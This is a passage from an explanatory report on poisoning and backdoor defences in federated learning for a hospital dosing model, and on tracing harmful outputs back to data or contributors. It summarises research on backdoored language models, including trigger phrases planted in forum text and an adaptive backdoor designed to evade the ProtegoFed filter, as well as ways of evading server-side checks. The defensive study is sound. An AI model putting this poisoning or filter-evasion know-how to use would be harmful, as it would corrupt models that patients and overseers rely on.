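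FedGT needs some groups without an attacker, because if every group tests positive, the server will flag every client. The design for 15 clients allows for up to five attackers, but even within that limit there is up to a 20% chance that every group contains one. Identifying the attackers also takes exponentially longer as the number of groups grows, so the method suits hospitals or banks much better than phones. It also relies on the server's test images to reveal the fault. Mislabelled horses lower the score on ordinary pictures of horses, but a backdoor might not affect any of the 100 test images unless one contains the trigger.

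### Applying robust rules to hidden updates

Another approach keeps the updates hidden and calculates only what a robust rule needs. With secret sharing, each client splits its update into pieces and sends them to the other clients. A few pieces reveal nothing about the update, but clients can do arithmetic on the pieces they hold, and the server can combine the results.

An early protocol of this kind lets the server learn the distance between every pair of updates, which is all the server needs to run Multi-Krum. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that these distances might reveal more than intended. They also note that each client's communication grows with the number of clients and that the calculation must be repeated every round.

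Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) designed *RFLPA* to need less communication and computation. It packs many values into each secret share, which cuts both by more than 75% compared with the earlier protocol, at similar accuracy. Like FLTrust, RFLPA compares each hospital's update with one that the server has trained on its own clean data. The server learns how similar the two are without seeing the hospital's update. These similarity scores could help an overseer decide which hospital to investigate. However, a kidney clinic will get a low score if the server's clean records include few kidney patients.

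A method called RFA reveals less. It approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, by calculating a series of weighted sums with secure aggregation. This does not reveal to the server who sent the outlier. RFA needs about three times the communication of ordinary secure aggregation in every round, and in the horse test it only reduced the error to 25.16%.

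### Proofs and trusted hardware

The fastest version of PoCoFL, the proof system for federated learning, lets a client show within seconds, at least for a very small model, that its hidden update has the right form and is not too large. The server learns nothing else about the update. A limit of 0.20 would block an update of 2.00 whether it came from an attacker or the kidney clinic.

Zhang and colleagues tested norm clipping, which limits the size of updates. Under model poisoning, clipping raised average accuracy on handwritten digits from 62.4% to 77.9%, but targeted attacks still succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 76.7% without clipping. These results suggest that a proof of size is useful against crude sabotage but would not stop the 50 false doses.

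Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer another way to avoid the conflict. The hospitals encrypt their updates, and a program inside the protected hardware decrypts them, applies any rule the hospitals have agreed on and releases the new model. It can also release a list of suspicious updates. Google's TEE-based keyboard system could check updates this way if its published training program included the check.

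A detection rule such as the median works exactly as well inside a TEE as outside. Running the program in a TEE usually adds little time, although the rule itself can be slow. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is very quick. A more elaborate defence, DeepSight, took 1.7 million times as long. The hospitals would also have to trust the TEE's hardware maker, which group testing and secret sharing do not require.

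For ten hospitals, a TEE seems the most flexible choice, because they can change the rule later without designing a new cryptographic protocol. If they do not trust the hardware, group testing is simpler than calculating on hidden updates and can identify a suspect, but the server would see sums from just a few hospitals at a time.

### How well the defences work

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. They used two public image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and two ways of running federated training. In half the tests the clients had similar data, and in the other half some clients had far more of certain kinds of image than others. There were 2,040 combinations in all. The table gives averages for some of the defences, including FLAME, which discards updates that point in unusual directions, clips the rest and adds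 random noise.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | Accuracy under model poisoning, photographs | Success of targeted attacks, digits | Success of targeted attacks, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
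| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on the digits and 71.2% on the photographs, so FLTrust prevented nearly all the damage from model poisoning. But targeted attacks on the photographs succeeded against it almost half the time. Multi-Krum stopped most of those attacks, but it did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on the digits. An overseer who does not know what kind of attack to expect has no obvious choice of defence, although FLAME was reasonably good at everything.

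The averages don't show how much less the defences generally helped when clients' data differed, which matters a great deal for hospitals. In one of the two kinds of training, FLAME kept accuracy at 74.6% under model poisoning when clients' photographs were similar, compared with 57.4% for plain averaging. When the clients' data differed, accuracy with FLAME was 51.7%, practically the same as the 51.1% with plain averaging, and accuracy with Multi-Krum fell to 46.0%. Uneven data made training harder even without an attack, but this explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are almost no robust defences for such data. FLTrust came closest, with 69.3% in the same test.

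Accuracy also depends on the number of attackers. In a separate test on the digits, Zhang and colleagues made 5, 10 or 24 of the 50 clients malicious. Under model poisoning, going from 5 to 24 reduced accuracy by about 35% with Krum and about 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with FLTrust. Krum's mathematical guarantee against f attackers requires more than 2f + 2 clients, so 50 clients are one too few for it to cover 24 attackers.

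None of these tests closely resembles the dosing project. In most of the targeted attacks, a malicious client poisoned 20 of every 64 images, or 31%, whereas the affected hospital has false doses in 0.5% of its records. Such a small share would probably be harder to find in the hospital's update. It might also do less harm, but the benchmark results don't show whether it would.

### Whether laboratory attacks are realistic

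Researchers have long disagreed about how much these experiments reveal about real systems. In 2022, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage, two of whom worked at Google, argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that many studies gave attackers powers they would rarely have against a real service, such as control of a large share of the devices. Under conditions they considered realistic, simple defences that required little computation made federated learning highly robust to attacks meant to degrade the whole model. Zhang and colleagues object that this work covered only small numbers of malicious clients and left the effect of larger groups unclear.

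In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (March 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues revisited the question with backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random for each round. They used six datasets of pictures, text and tables. In the realistic version of the simulation, clients had different data, computers and connections, and some updates never arrived. The idealised version mostly removed these differences.

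Selecting clients at random alone makes an attack much harder. To be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients in a round of 10, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients. A particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row, but some published attacks assume that the same malicious clients take part round after round.

Chen and colleagues measured the attacks' success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in one round may be gone in the next. In the idealised version, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. In the realistic version, results varied widely. On Texas hospital discharge records, one attack that uses rare inputs still worked consistently, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, an attack worked well at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's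 ordinary accuracy also collapsed, so its operator would probably have noticed. Several attacks on pictures and text remained highly successful.

These results support the claim that laboratory studies exaggerate the danger, but they do not show that real systems are safe. Chen and colleagues tested plain averaging without a robust defence, so their experiment does not measure how well such defences would have worked. They had reason to test it that way, because many real systems may well have no such defence. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed offered a robust aggregation rule.

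Their argument also applies mainly to phones, as they say. A hospital consortium usually includes all its members in every round, so an attacker who controls one hospital never has to wait to be selected. Chen and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Twenty percent of ten million phones is two million, but 20% of ten hospitals is only two. Even without an attacker, two hospitals that buy the same faulty software could make up that share of bad clients.

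Xhemrishi and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would control a hospital's or bank's training software while it runs, and expect the main danger to be bad data that were there before training began. If so, many of the most sophisticated attacks on updates matter less to hospitals. But the defence then has to find updates that uncompromised software produced from mostly good records, and these are harder to recognise than obviously manipulated ones.

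### Poisoned text at many honest clients

Comparing updates becomes much less useful when most clients hold some of the same poisoned data. Suppose all ten hospitals train a chatbot on text from patients' forums, where somebody has posted messages that link a trigger phrase to a harmful answer. The hospitals' updates all push the model towards the same backdoor, so none is an outlier, and the median will include the backdoor too.

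In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with language models that answer questions. They divided four datasets among 25 honest clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. In one typical test, the backdoor worked 98.08% of the time without a defence, 96.75% with Krum and 97.29% with the median. In a separate experiment, the backdoor started working when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned.

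The clients could search their own records, but many have too few for the pattern to be clear. When ten clients each used an existing filter on their own data, it found only 48.82% of the poisoned examples in one test. ProtegoFed improves on this by letting clients share a little information before training starts:

1. Each client calculates how every example would change a small part of the model, then converts these changes into frequencies, much as audio software separates low notes from high ones. Poisoned examples tend to stand out at low frequencies, because a backdoor teaches the model to give one answer to many different questions.
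2. The client sorts its examples into clusters and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
3. The server sorts these averages into clusters as well. It takes the largest cluster as clean and sends its average back to everyone.
4. Each client sorts its examples again with this shared average included, and keeps only the cluster that contains it.

In the main tests, the filter found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor stopped working completely. The extra steps took about 13 seconds, or around 1% of the training time. The filter also removed some clean examples, which made up roughly a quarter of the examples removed in the hardest of these tests. When there was no poison, the filter reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

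Sharing the average helped most when a client had more poisoned examples than clean ones, because its largest cluster was then the poisoned one. In one test, 60% of the clients were in this position, half of them poisoned by one attacker and half by another. The clients found 11.09% of the poisoned examples when working alone and 98.76% with the shared average. The method fails if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones at every client, because the shared average is then poisoned too.

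ProtegoFed relies on clients to remove their poisoned examples honestly. When 40% of the clients were malicious and kept theirs, the honest clients still found 99.49% of their own poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked 40.29% of the time in the finished model. Adding a filter for suspicious updates at the server reduced that rate to zero. A consortium could therefore use both checks, but the server's filter needs access to the updates, which again conflicts with secure aggregation. The server also receives a separate average from each client. Zhao and colleagues point out that this average corresponds to no real example, but it still reveals something about that client's data to the server.

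Attackers may also adapt. Zhao and colleagues tried a backdoor designed to look more like clean data at the frequencies the filter examines. ProtegoFed found only 62% of those examples, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. This is encouraging, although they tested only one such design.

For the dosing model, the hospitals would need a similar filter that works on tables of patient data instead of text, and nobody has shown that this one would. The general approach is still promising. As with the suggestion that the hospitals exchange a small table of typical doses, the people with access to the records do the searching, and comparing sites shows them what to look for.

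### Hospitals compared with phones

A hospital consortium is probably easier to protect than a network of millions of phones, mainly because its members are known. If the server flags a hospital, somebody can call its pharmacist and ask about its kidney patients. The consortium can also require each member to register its dataset, allow visits and sign a contract with penalties. Nobody can do this with ten million phone owners, and an attacker may be able to enrol fake phones.

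If the overseer can look only at the updates, hospitals lose much of this advantage. Each of ten hospitals has a tenth of the influence in every round, whereas each phone in a round of ten thousand has about a ten-thousandth. With so few hospitals, an overseer also has little basis for deciding what is normal. If one phone in a hundred is unusual in the way the kidney clinic is, a round of ten thousand contains about a hundred such phones, and a server that can see their updates can recognise them as a group. Among ten hospitals, the kidney clinic may be the only one of its kind.

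The hospitals should therefore use update checks mainly to decide where to look. If the server flags the kidney clinic, a pharmacist can confirm within a day that its low doses are right. If it flags the hospital with the 50 false doses, a pharmacist there can find them. But that hospital's update may look normal, so its pharmacist should check a sample of the records even when the server hasn't flagged it.

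## Tracing a harmful output back to data or a contributor

Suppose the checks miss the 50 false doses. Some months after release, the dosing model recommends 15 mg a day for an 84-year-old woman with weak kidneys who should take 5 mg. An investigator should check the clinic's input before the training data, because a sound model can recommend a wrong dose if it is given the wrong body weight. She can find the input in the clinic's log, much as New York's financial regulator used a lender's records of individual decisions to investigate the Apple Card. If the model still recommends 15 mg when given the correct input, the fault is in the model.

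"Tracing" the dose can then mean finding training data that match it, estimating which data caused it, or identifying who supplied those data. The answers can differ. A search for patients over 80 on 15 mg might find a man at the kidney clinic whose consultant chose that dose for a good reason. His record matches, but the model would probably have recommended 15 mg without it. The cause may be the 50 false records at another hospital, even if none of them describes a patient quite like this one. That hospital supplied the records, but the person who altered them may work for its software contractor. (Tracing leaked records to a research team, as UK Biobank has had to do, is a separate problem, because it need not involve a model.)

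### Searching the training text for a match

Text matching is the easiest of these tasks if the investigator can read all the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool for the OLMo language models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works like this:

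1. It finds every stretch of the model's reply that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. For a reply of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines extracts from the same document.
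5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the user's question and the whole reply.

The search is fast because the developers built a sorted index of the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows, so occurrences of the same phrase are next to one another. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the program finds where the reply from that word onward would fall in the list and checks the two neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged 4.46 seconds per reply.

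In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the phrase in the training data and linked to the original web page, where a reader could judge whether the source was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it even had it not been trained on any particular one of them.

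Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke up what would have been a long match. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. A poisoner who words every document differently would cause the same problem.

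Text matching helps little with the dosing model, whose output is just "15 mg". An investigator could search for similar patients instead. In a data lake she could do that with one query, while in a federated project each hospital would have to search its own records and report what it found.

### Estimating which records caused the output

The direct way to test whether a record caused an output is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. At 20 hours per training run, doing this for each of 100,000 records would take about 228 years. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training record z and a test case t, the score is

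I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms mean the following:

- **L(t), the test loss,** measures how far the model is from a chosen answer. To investigate the dangerous dose, the chosen answer is 15 mg.
- **∇L(t), the gradient of the test loss,** lists how much this loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The raised T means that the formula multiplies this list by the rest of the expression to get a single number.
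- **∇L(z), the gradient of the training loss,** is the same list for the training record.
- **H, the Hessian,** describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model's parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves gently, because a single record can move the parameters further in those directions.

With the minus sign, the score estimates how the test loss would change if the record counted slightly more in training. A negative score means the record pulls the model towards the chosen answer. Some papers, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), leave out the minus sign and estimate the effect of removing the record.

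A one-parameter model shows how this works. The affected hospital has 100 patients over 80 with weak kidneys. All took 5 mg, but 50 have a false 15 mg in their records. The parameter w is the dose the model recommends for the whole group, and the loss is half the squared difference between w and the recorded dose. Training sets w to the average recorded dose, 10 mg. The gradient is w minus the dose in question, which is −5 for the chosen answer of 15 mg, −5 for a false record and +5 for a true one. The Hessian is 1. Each false record therefore scores −(−5 × 1 × −5) = −25 and each true one scores +25, so the formula correctly separates them.

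To predict the effect of deleting one record, the investigator reverses the sign and divides by the number of records. For a false record, this predicts that the test loss will rise by 0.25. Retraining without the record raises it by 0.254, so the estimate is very close.

The formula is much less accurate for all 50 false records together. It predicts that each deletion will lower the dose by 0.05 mg, so deleting all 50 should lower it by 2.5 mg, to 7.5 mg. The model retrained without them recommends 5 mg. Each estimate assumes that the other 49 false records are still there, so adding the estimates understates the group's effect.

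The formula also assumes that training has found a minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach, and their Hessian may have no inverse. The usual mathematical fixes change what the score measures. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of how the trained model responds to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full for most models. With a million parameters it has a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it.

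### How well the estimates agree with retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) tested four methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and used rank correlation to compare the methods' predictions with the real results for 50 test texts. A correlation of 1 means a method put the results in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance.

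| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

EK-FAC and TrackStar are influence functions. MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have changed the result. It is far more accurate here than the other two, but it needs states saved during training, so an operator who kept only the finished model cannot use it.

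Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a different test in *dattri-LLM*, removing one training text at a time. On GPT-2, MAGIC scored 0.833, and a method that accounts for the training program's adjustable step sizes scored 0.845. The training run was very short, covering 512 texts in 16 steps of 32.

Tracing is harder over longer training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the quantity MAGIC carries backwards grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, it would be about 90 times larger after 1,000 steps. MAGIC's scores agreed well with retraining for shorter stretches of a training run, but not for the full run. The scores also depend on the order in which the model saw the documents. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that scores from a single order can contain noise that the method's own validation does not reveal, so an investigator should repeat the calculation with several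 orders before blaming a document.

A high-ranking example may also have little obvious connection to the output. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained again without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the first model knew, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves. In the Wikipedia tests with a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. They warn that errors in such rankings could lead to "unwarranted blame".

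The experiment also shows why a fact, or a harmful belief, may have no single source. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia reduced the model's accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model no longer gave 261 facts correctly, but it still gave others correctly and got some right that it had previously got wrong.

The amount of computation required also limits the method. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that, for a model with 32 billion parameters, the gradient for one training example takes up 62.4 gigabytes. Its technique compresses this to about 116 kilobytes, in 0.247 seconds per example on one high-end processor. A million examples would then need about 116 gigabytes and just under three days, which is manageable for fine-tuning data. At the same rate,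 OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take 25 years on one processor.

Retraining was impractical at that size, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely the compressed scores matched EK-FAC's uncompressed ones. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with retraining, because EK-FAC's scores agreed only loosely with retraining in the GPT-2 test.

Influence scores can still help shortlist records for checking. Quirke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to biological hazards and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that contributed most to its knowledge of the subject. Retraining without those tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. On a smaller scale, an investigator can have a pharmacist check the highest-scoring records, then retrain the dosing model without the false ones.

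### Leaving out one hospital

In federated learning, the server cannot calculate a record's gradient because it does not have the record. The hospitals could calculate the scores, but an investigator would have to trust their answers. Tracing the dose to a hospital and leaving that hospital to search for the individual records is easier.

The investigator can retrain the model, leaving out one hospital at a time, as she could with pooled data, but the other nine have to take part in every run.

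If the server kept every update, it can instead recalculate the averages without the suspect. This takes seconds, but the result is only approximate over many rounds. Suppose the suspect's update raised the average for one parameter from 0.50 to 0.52. The other nine hospitals then started the next round from 0.52, so their saved updates partly reflect the suspect's update.

Leaving out one hospital can also miss a fault that two hospitals share. Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model together. B and C use the same faulty software, which records 15 mg for patients who took 5 mg, and A treats almost no such patients. The model recommends 10 mg too much if B or C takes part, and the right dose if neither does. Removing only B or only C changes nothing, because the other's records still lead the model to the wrong dose. All three hospitals get a score of zero, although the fault comes from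 B and C.

### Sharing out responsibility with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this problem by considering every order in which the hospitals could have joined. A hospital's Shapley value is the average, across all these orders, of the change it causes when it joins.

| Order of joining | Excess dose added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 mg | 10 mg | 0 mg |
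| A, C, B | 0 mg | 0 mg | 10 mg |
| B, A, C | 0 mg | 10 mg | 0 mg |
| B, C, A | 0 mg | 10 mg | 0 mg |
| C, A, B | 0 mg | 0 mg | 10 mg |
| C, B, A | 0 mg | 0 mg | 10 mg |
| **Average** | **0 mg** | **5 mg** | **5 mg** |

The values add up to the whole excess of 10 mg, split equally between B and C. They measure causal contribution, not guilt, so they would be the same if B had planted its false records deliberately and C had merely bought bad software.

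An exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group of hospitals. Three hospitals form only seven groups, but ten form 1,023, which would take more than two years at 20 hours per model. The federated Shapley value avoids this by using the updates that hospitals have already sent. In each round, the server tests models built from different combinations of these updates and divides the change in performance among the hospitals. It then adds up each hospital's shares over all the rounds.

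The investigator also has to choose what to measure. Projects that use Shapley values to reward their members usually measure the model's overall accuracy, so a hospital with 9,950 good records and 50 false ones may raise accuracy and get an excellent score. To trace the dangerous dose, the server has to test the model trained on each combination of members' data, using the records of the patient who received the dose or of similar patients.

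### Following one output through the network

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) avoids testing combinations of clients. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Federated averaging makes each weight in the shared model an average of the clients' weights, so the server can work out how much of a neuron's output came from each client.

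Suppose two hospitals of equal size have weights of 0.2 and 1.0 for the same input. The shared model uses 0.6. If the input is 3, the neuron gets 1.8, of which 0.3 comes from the first hospital and 1.5 from the second. For client k and neuron j, the general formula is

contribution = cⱼ · pₖ · Σᵢ wₖᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's i-th input, wₖᵢ is the client's weight for that input, and pₖ is the client's share of all training records. The factor cⱼ measures how much the model's final output would change if the neuron's result changed slightly. TraceFL sums each client's contributions over all active neurons, counting later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into shares that add up to 1.

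Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six collections of images and text, including bowel-tissue images and abdominal scans. When the model's predictions were correct, TraceFL identified a responsible client about 99% of the time. But "responsible" meant only that the client held training data with the predicted label. If six of ten hospitals had images labelled "mucus", identifying any of the six counted as a success, so the task was easier than the 99% figure suggests.

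Their test of wrong predictions is more relevant. They changed one label in one client's data, for example by labelling a hospital's images of cancer-related tissue as fat. TraceFL identified the faulty client among ten with an average accuracy of 99.3%, while an older method was 32% accurate on the image collections. TraceFL also remained accurate when the researchers added noise to protect privacy.

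This is impressive, but the 50 false doses would be harder to trace. They make up 0.5% of one hospital's records and half of those for one group of patients, and every hospital has some patients who correctly take 15 mg. TraceFL also divides responsibility only among the clients whose models went into the round being examined. That is enough for a consortium of hospitals that all take part in every round, but a phone that planted a backdoor in round 12 would not appear in an analysis of round 200. Because TraceFL needs each client's separate model, it also does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

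### Scores that a participant can manipulate

These accuracy figures assume that clients do not try to influence their scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single client among ten can do so. In nine tests, the client with the lowest Shapley-type score rose from last place to between second and seventh. Its score also rose when the researchers measured contributions by leaving out one client at a time.

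The model's accuracy was a weak sign of manipulation. It rose in three of the nine tests and fell in six, by at most 4.4 percentage points. A common filter for unusual updates almost never identified the manipulating client and did worse than picking one of the ten clients at random.

Gao and colleagues tested a manipulating client that wanted credit, not a poisoner trying to avoid blame. Their result still matters to an investigator because the manipulation also changed some honest clients' scores. A hospital should not lose its place in a consortium or face a penalty because of such a score alone. A pharmacist should look at its records first.

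### Marking data in advance

A data owner can also try to make its contribution recognisable before training starts. When a language model writes text, a watermarking program can use a secret key to make the model slightly favour certain words. Readers do not notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it. Another model trained on enough of this text may come to favour the same words, and the owner can test for this.

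*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) tried this with 30 simulated clients. In one test, two clients (6.6%) used watermarked text. One type of watermark left a signal in the finished model that had about a 1 in 10²⁴ probability of appearing by chance. With a different collection of text and the same size of model, that probability was about 1 in 40 million. The second type left no detectable signal.

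An uncooperative server could remove the signal with almost no loss of quality, because the watermarked clients' updates looked different from the rest. For the same reason, a server that discards unusual updates to defend against poisoning may also discard the evidence that an honest owner needs to prove its contribution.

A watermark would not help much in tracing the dangerous dose. The method works only on machine-written text, and a hospital cannot alter patients' doses to embed a watermark. The marked clients in the experiment also shared one key, so a positive test showed that the group had contributed but not which member had. A positive test also does not show that their data caused a particular answer.

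### What the server has to keep

An investigator can use client-level methods months later only if somebody kept the training records. For each round, she needs the model that the server sent out, the list of participants, each hospital's update and record count, and the exact version of the averaging program. With ten hospitals and 200 rounds, the updates take up about 8 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters and 56 terabytes for one with 7 billion.

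Keeping an archive is a bigger problem for privacy than for storage. It would let a thief or a curious employee study every hospital's updates from every round, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

A reasonable compromise is for each hospital to store its own updates and give the server a hash of each one. After an incident, the investigator can ask for the files and check them against the hashes. A hospital could still claim to have lost its files, but she would notice if it handed over different ones. If all ten cooperate, she can also combine their updates and compare the result with the sum the server recorded in that round. This reveals the updates only to the investigator, and only after an incident, rather than to the server in every round.

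The hospitals should also keep the models they received. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* points out that a dishonest server can change how much weight each client gets or create different versions of the model. An investigator who had only the server's records might blame a hospital for something the server did.

Hardware-protected training can be designed to destroy evidence. In Google's keyboard system, for example, an investigator cannot retrain the model on the same data once the keys to that data have expired.

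### Re-running the training in a TRE

A trusted research environment (TRE) suits this kind of investigation because the records, the code and each research team's work are already in one controlled system. If the operator kept the exact dataset and the training code, the investigator can search for similar patients, calculate influence scores and retrain the model without a suspect source. She doesn't need copies of anyone's records, but her list of the most influential patients is personal data, so she would have to study it inside the TRE and take out only her conclusions.

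All this depends on the operator keeping both the data and the code. A log of who ran a program is not enough if the operator has since deleted the program or replaced the dataset with a newer version. If the model has left the TRE and the harmful output occurred in a clinic, the investigator also needs the clinic's input and a hash of its model file to confirm that she is testing the same model.

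### Removing the source from the model

Retraining without the false records is still the surest remedy, but the investigator has to find nearly all of them. If she finds only 30 of the 50, the one-parameter model still recommends 7.9 mg instead of 5 mg. In a federated project, the hospitals also have to take part again, and some may have left the consortium.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen records from a finished model without full retraining. Some methods adjust the parameters so that the model fits those records less well. Others train the model a little longer on the remaining data, and others subtract the effect that influence functions predict. Subtraction can fail, as in the one-parameter model, where removing the predicted effect of the 50 false records leaves a dose of 7.5 mg.

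Unlearning methods have also performed poorly in experiments on real networks. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a relatively large computing budget.

It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor that survives unlearning, just as they can miss the original one. The best check is to compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the bad records, but anyone who has the retrained model no longer needs the unlearned one. For the patient who withdrew her consent, an overseer could try membership inference, but that test is unreliable for a single record.

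Another option is to build the model from removable parts. The ten hospitals could each train a separate dosing model and average the recommendations. If nine models recommend 5 mg and the affected hospital's model recommends 15 mg, the patient gets 6 mg, and the investigator can see which model raised the dose. Deleting that model brings the dose back to 5 mg without retraining. But each model learns from only 10,000 records, so it may recommend poor doses for rare kinds of patient.

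FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI and its partners presented in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. Each data owner starts with the same public model and separately trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data, without sharing that data. The developers then combine the experts into one model, where a router controls how much each expert contributes for each piece of text. In tests with models of up to 37 billion parameters, adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by 41% on average.

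If a data owner withdraws, the operator deletes the expert trained on that owner's data, and the other experts need no retraining because they never learned from it. An investigator can also switch off one expert at a time and repeat the question that produced a harmful answer. Testing the model without one contributor this way takes seconds instead of hours, but it can miss a fault that two experts share, and it cannot find a fault in the public model they all started from.

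Deleting an expert also loses what it learned from its owner's good records. But in the dosing project, the affected hospital could correct the false doses, train a new expert on its own computers and send it back, without the other nine hospitals having to do anything.

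## Controlling and watching what leaves the environment

An investigator can examine the dangerous dose only if somebody recorded the request that led to it. Who has that record depends on where the finished model runs, and very little on whether the training data sat in a data lake or stayed at ten hospitals.

### One served model or many copies

Suppose the hospitals run the dosing model on one server. A doctor sends a patient's age, weight and kidney function and gets back a dose. For each request, the server's query log records the time, the clinic's account, the patient details, the model version and the dose. The hospitals approved the model only for adults, so if a clinic starts using it on children, the operator can find ages under 18 in the log the same day. She can then phone the clinic, close its account or set the server to refuse such requests. If the model turns out to be faulty,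 she replaces one file and looks up which clinics received doses from the faulty version.

If each clinic installs its own copy of the model, the hospitals no longer see any requests. A clinic's software may keep a log, but the hospitals can read it only if their licence gives them that right and the clinic cooperates. To withdraw a faulty model, they have to ask every clinic to delete its copy and trust that it has done so. They may not know about copies that a clinic has passed on.

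Federated learning normally gives every client a copy of the model, because each hospital needs one to train on its own data. After 200 rounds, each of the ten hospitals has received 200 versions, the last of which is usually almost as good as the finished model. The consortium can run the final version on a single server, but every member already has a near-identical file that it could use for something else. Preventing this takes extra work, such as training inside locked-down software that hospital staff cannot copy from. The demonstration in which hospital C was blocked from running a model it had helped to train is an exception to normal practice.

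A model trained on records that never left their owners can be harder to monitor than one trained in a data lake, because federated training distributes copies of the model before anyone has discussed release. A data lake's operator can also hand out copies, but has to decide to do so.

Query logs can contain false entries, since a doctor can type 18 for a child of 12. The log identifies the account but not the person using it, and the operator cannot tell whether a clinic used the answer to treat a patient or to set an insurance premium. Over a year, the log also becomes a central collection of patients' details, which the hospitals used federated learning to avoid. Recording only age bands and doses would reduce that risk, but an investigator would then lack the body weight needed to explain a wrong dose. The operator could instead encrypt the full entries and have two hospitals hold the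 keys, so that nobody could open the entries without both.

A user can also copy a served model without receiving the file, by sending it thousands of invented patient records and training an imitation on the answers. A limit on requests slows this, and an account that asks about 5,000 patients in a week stands out if the clinic treats 40. But once the imitation exists, the hospitals' server has no record of its use.

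### Why a model is harder to check than a table

A checker can read a whole table before it leaves a trusted research environment (TRE), and the table does not change afterwards. But a trained model may contain personal data that nobody can see by opening the file, and people can run new queries on it for years.

Some models store their training records. A nearest-neighbour model works by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so anyone who receives the model file also receives those patients' records. A decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, can do the same on a smaller scale. If only one patient in the training data was over 90, weighed less than 40 kg and had failing kidneys, the tree may have a branch that contains only her, and the dose it recommends there will be the one she was given.

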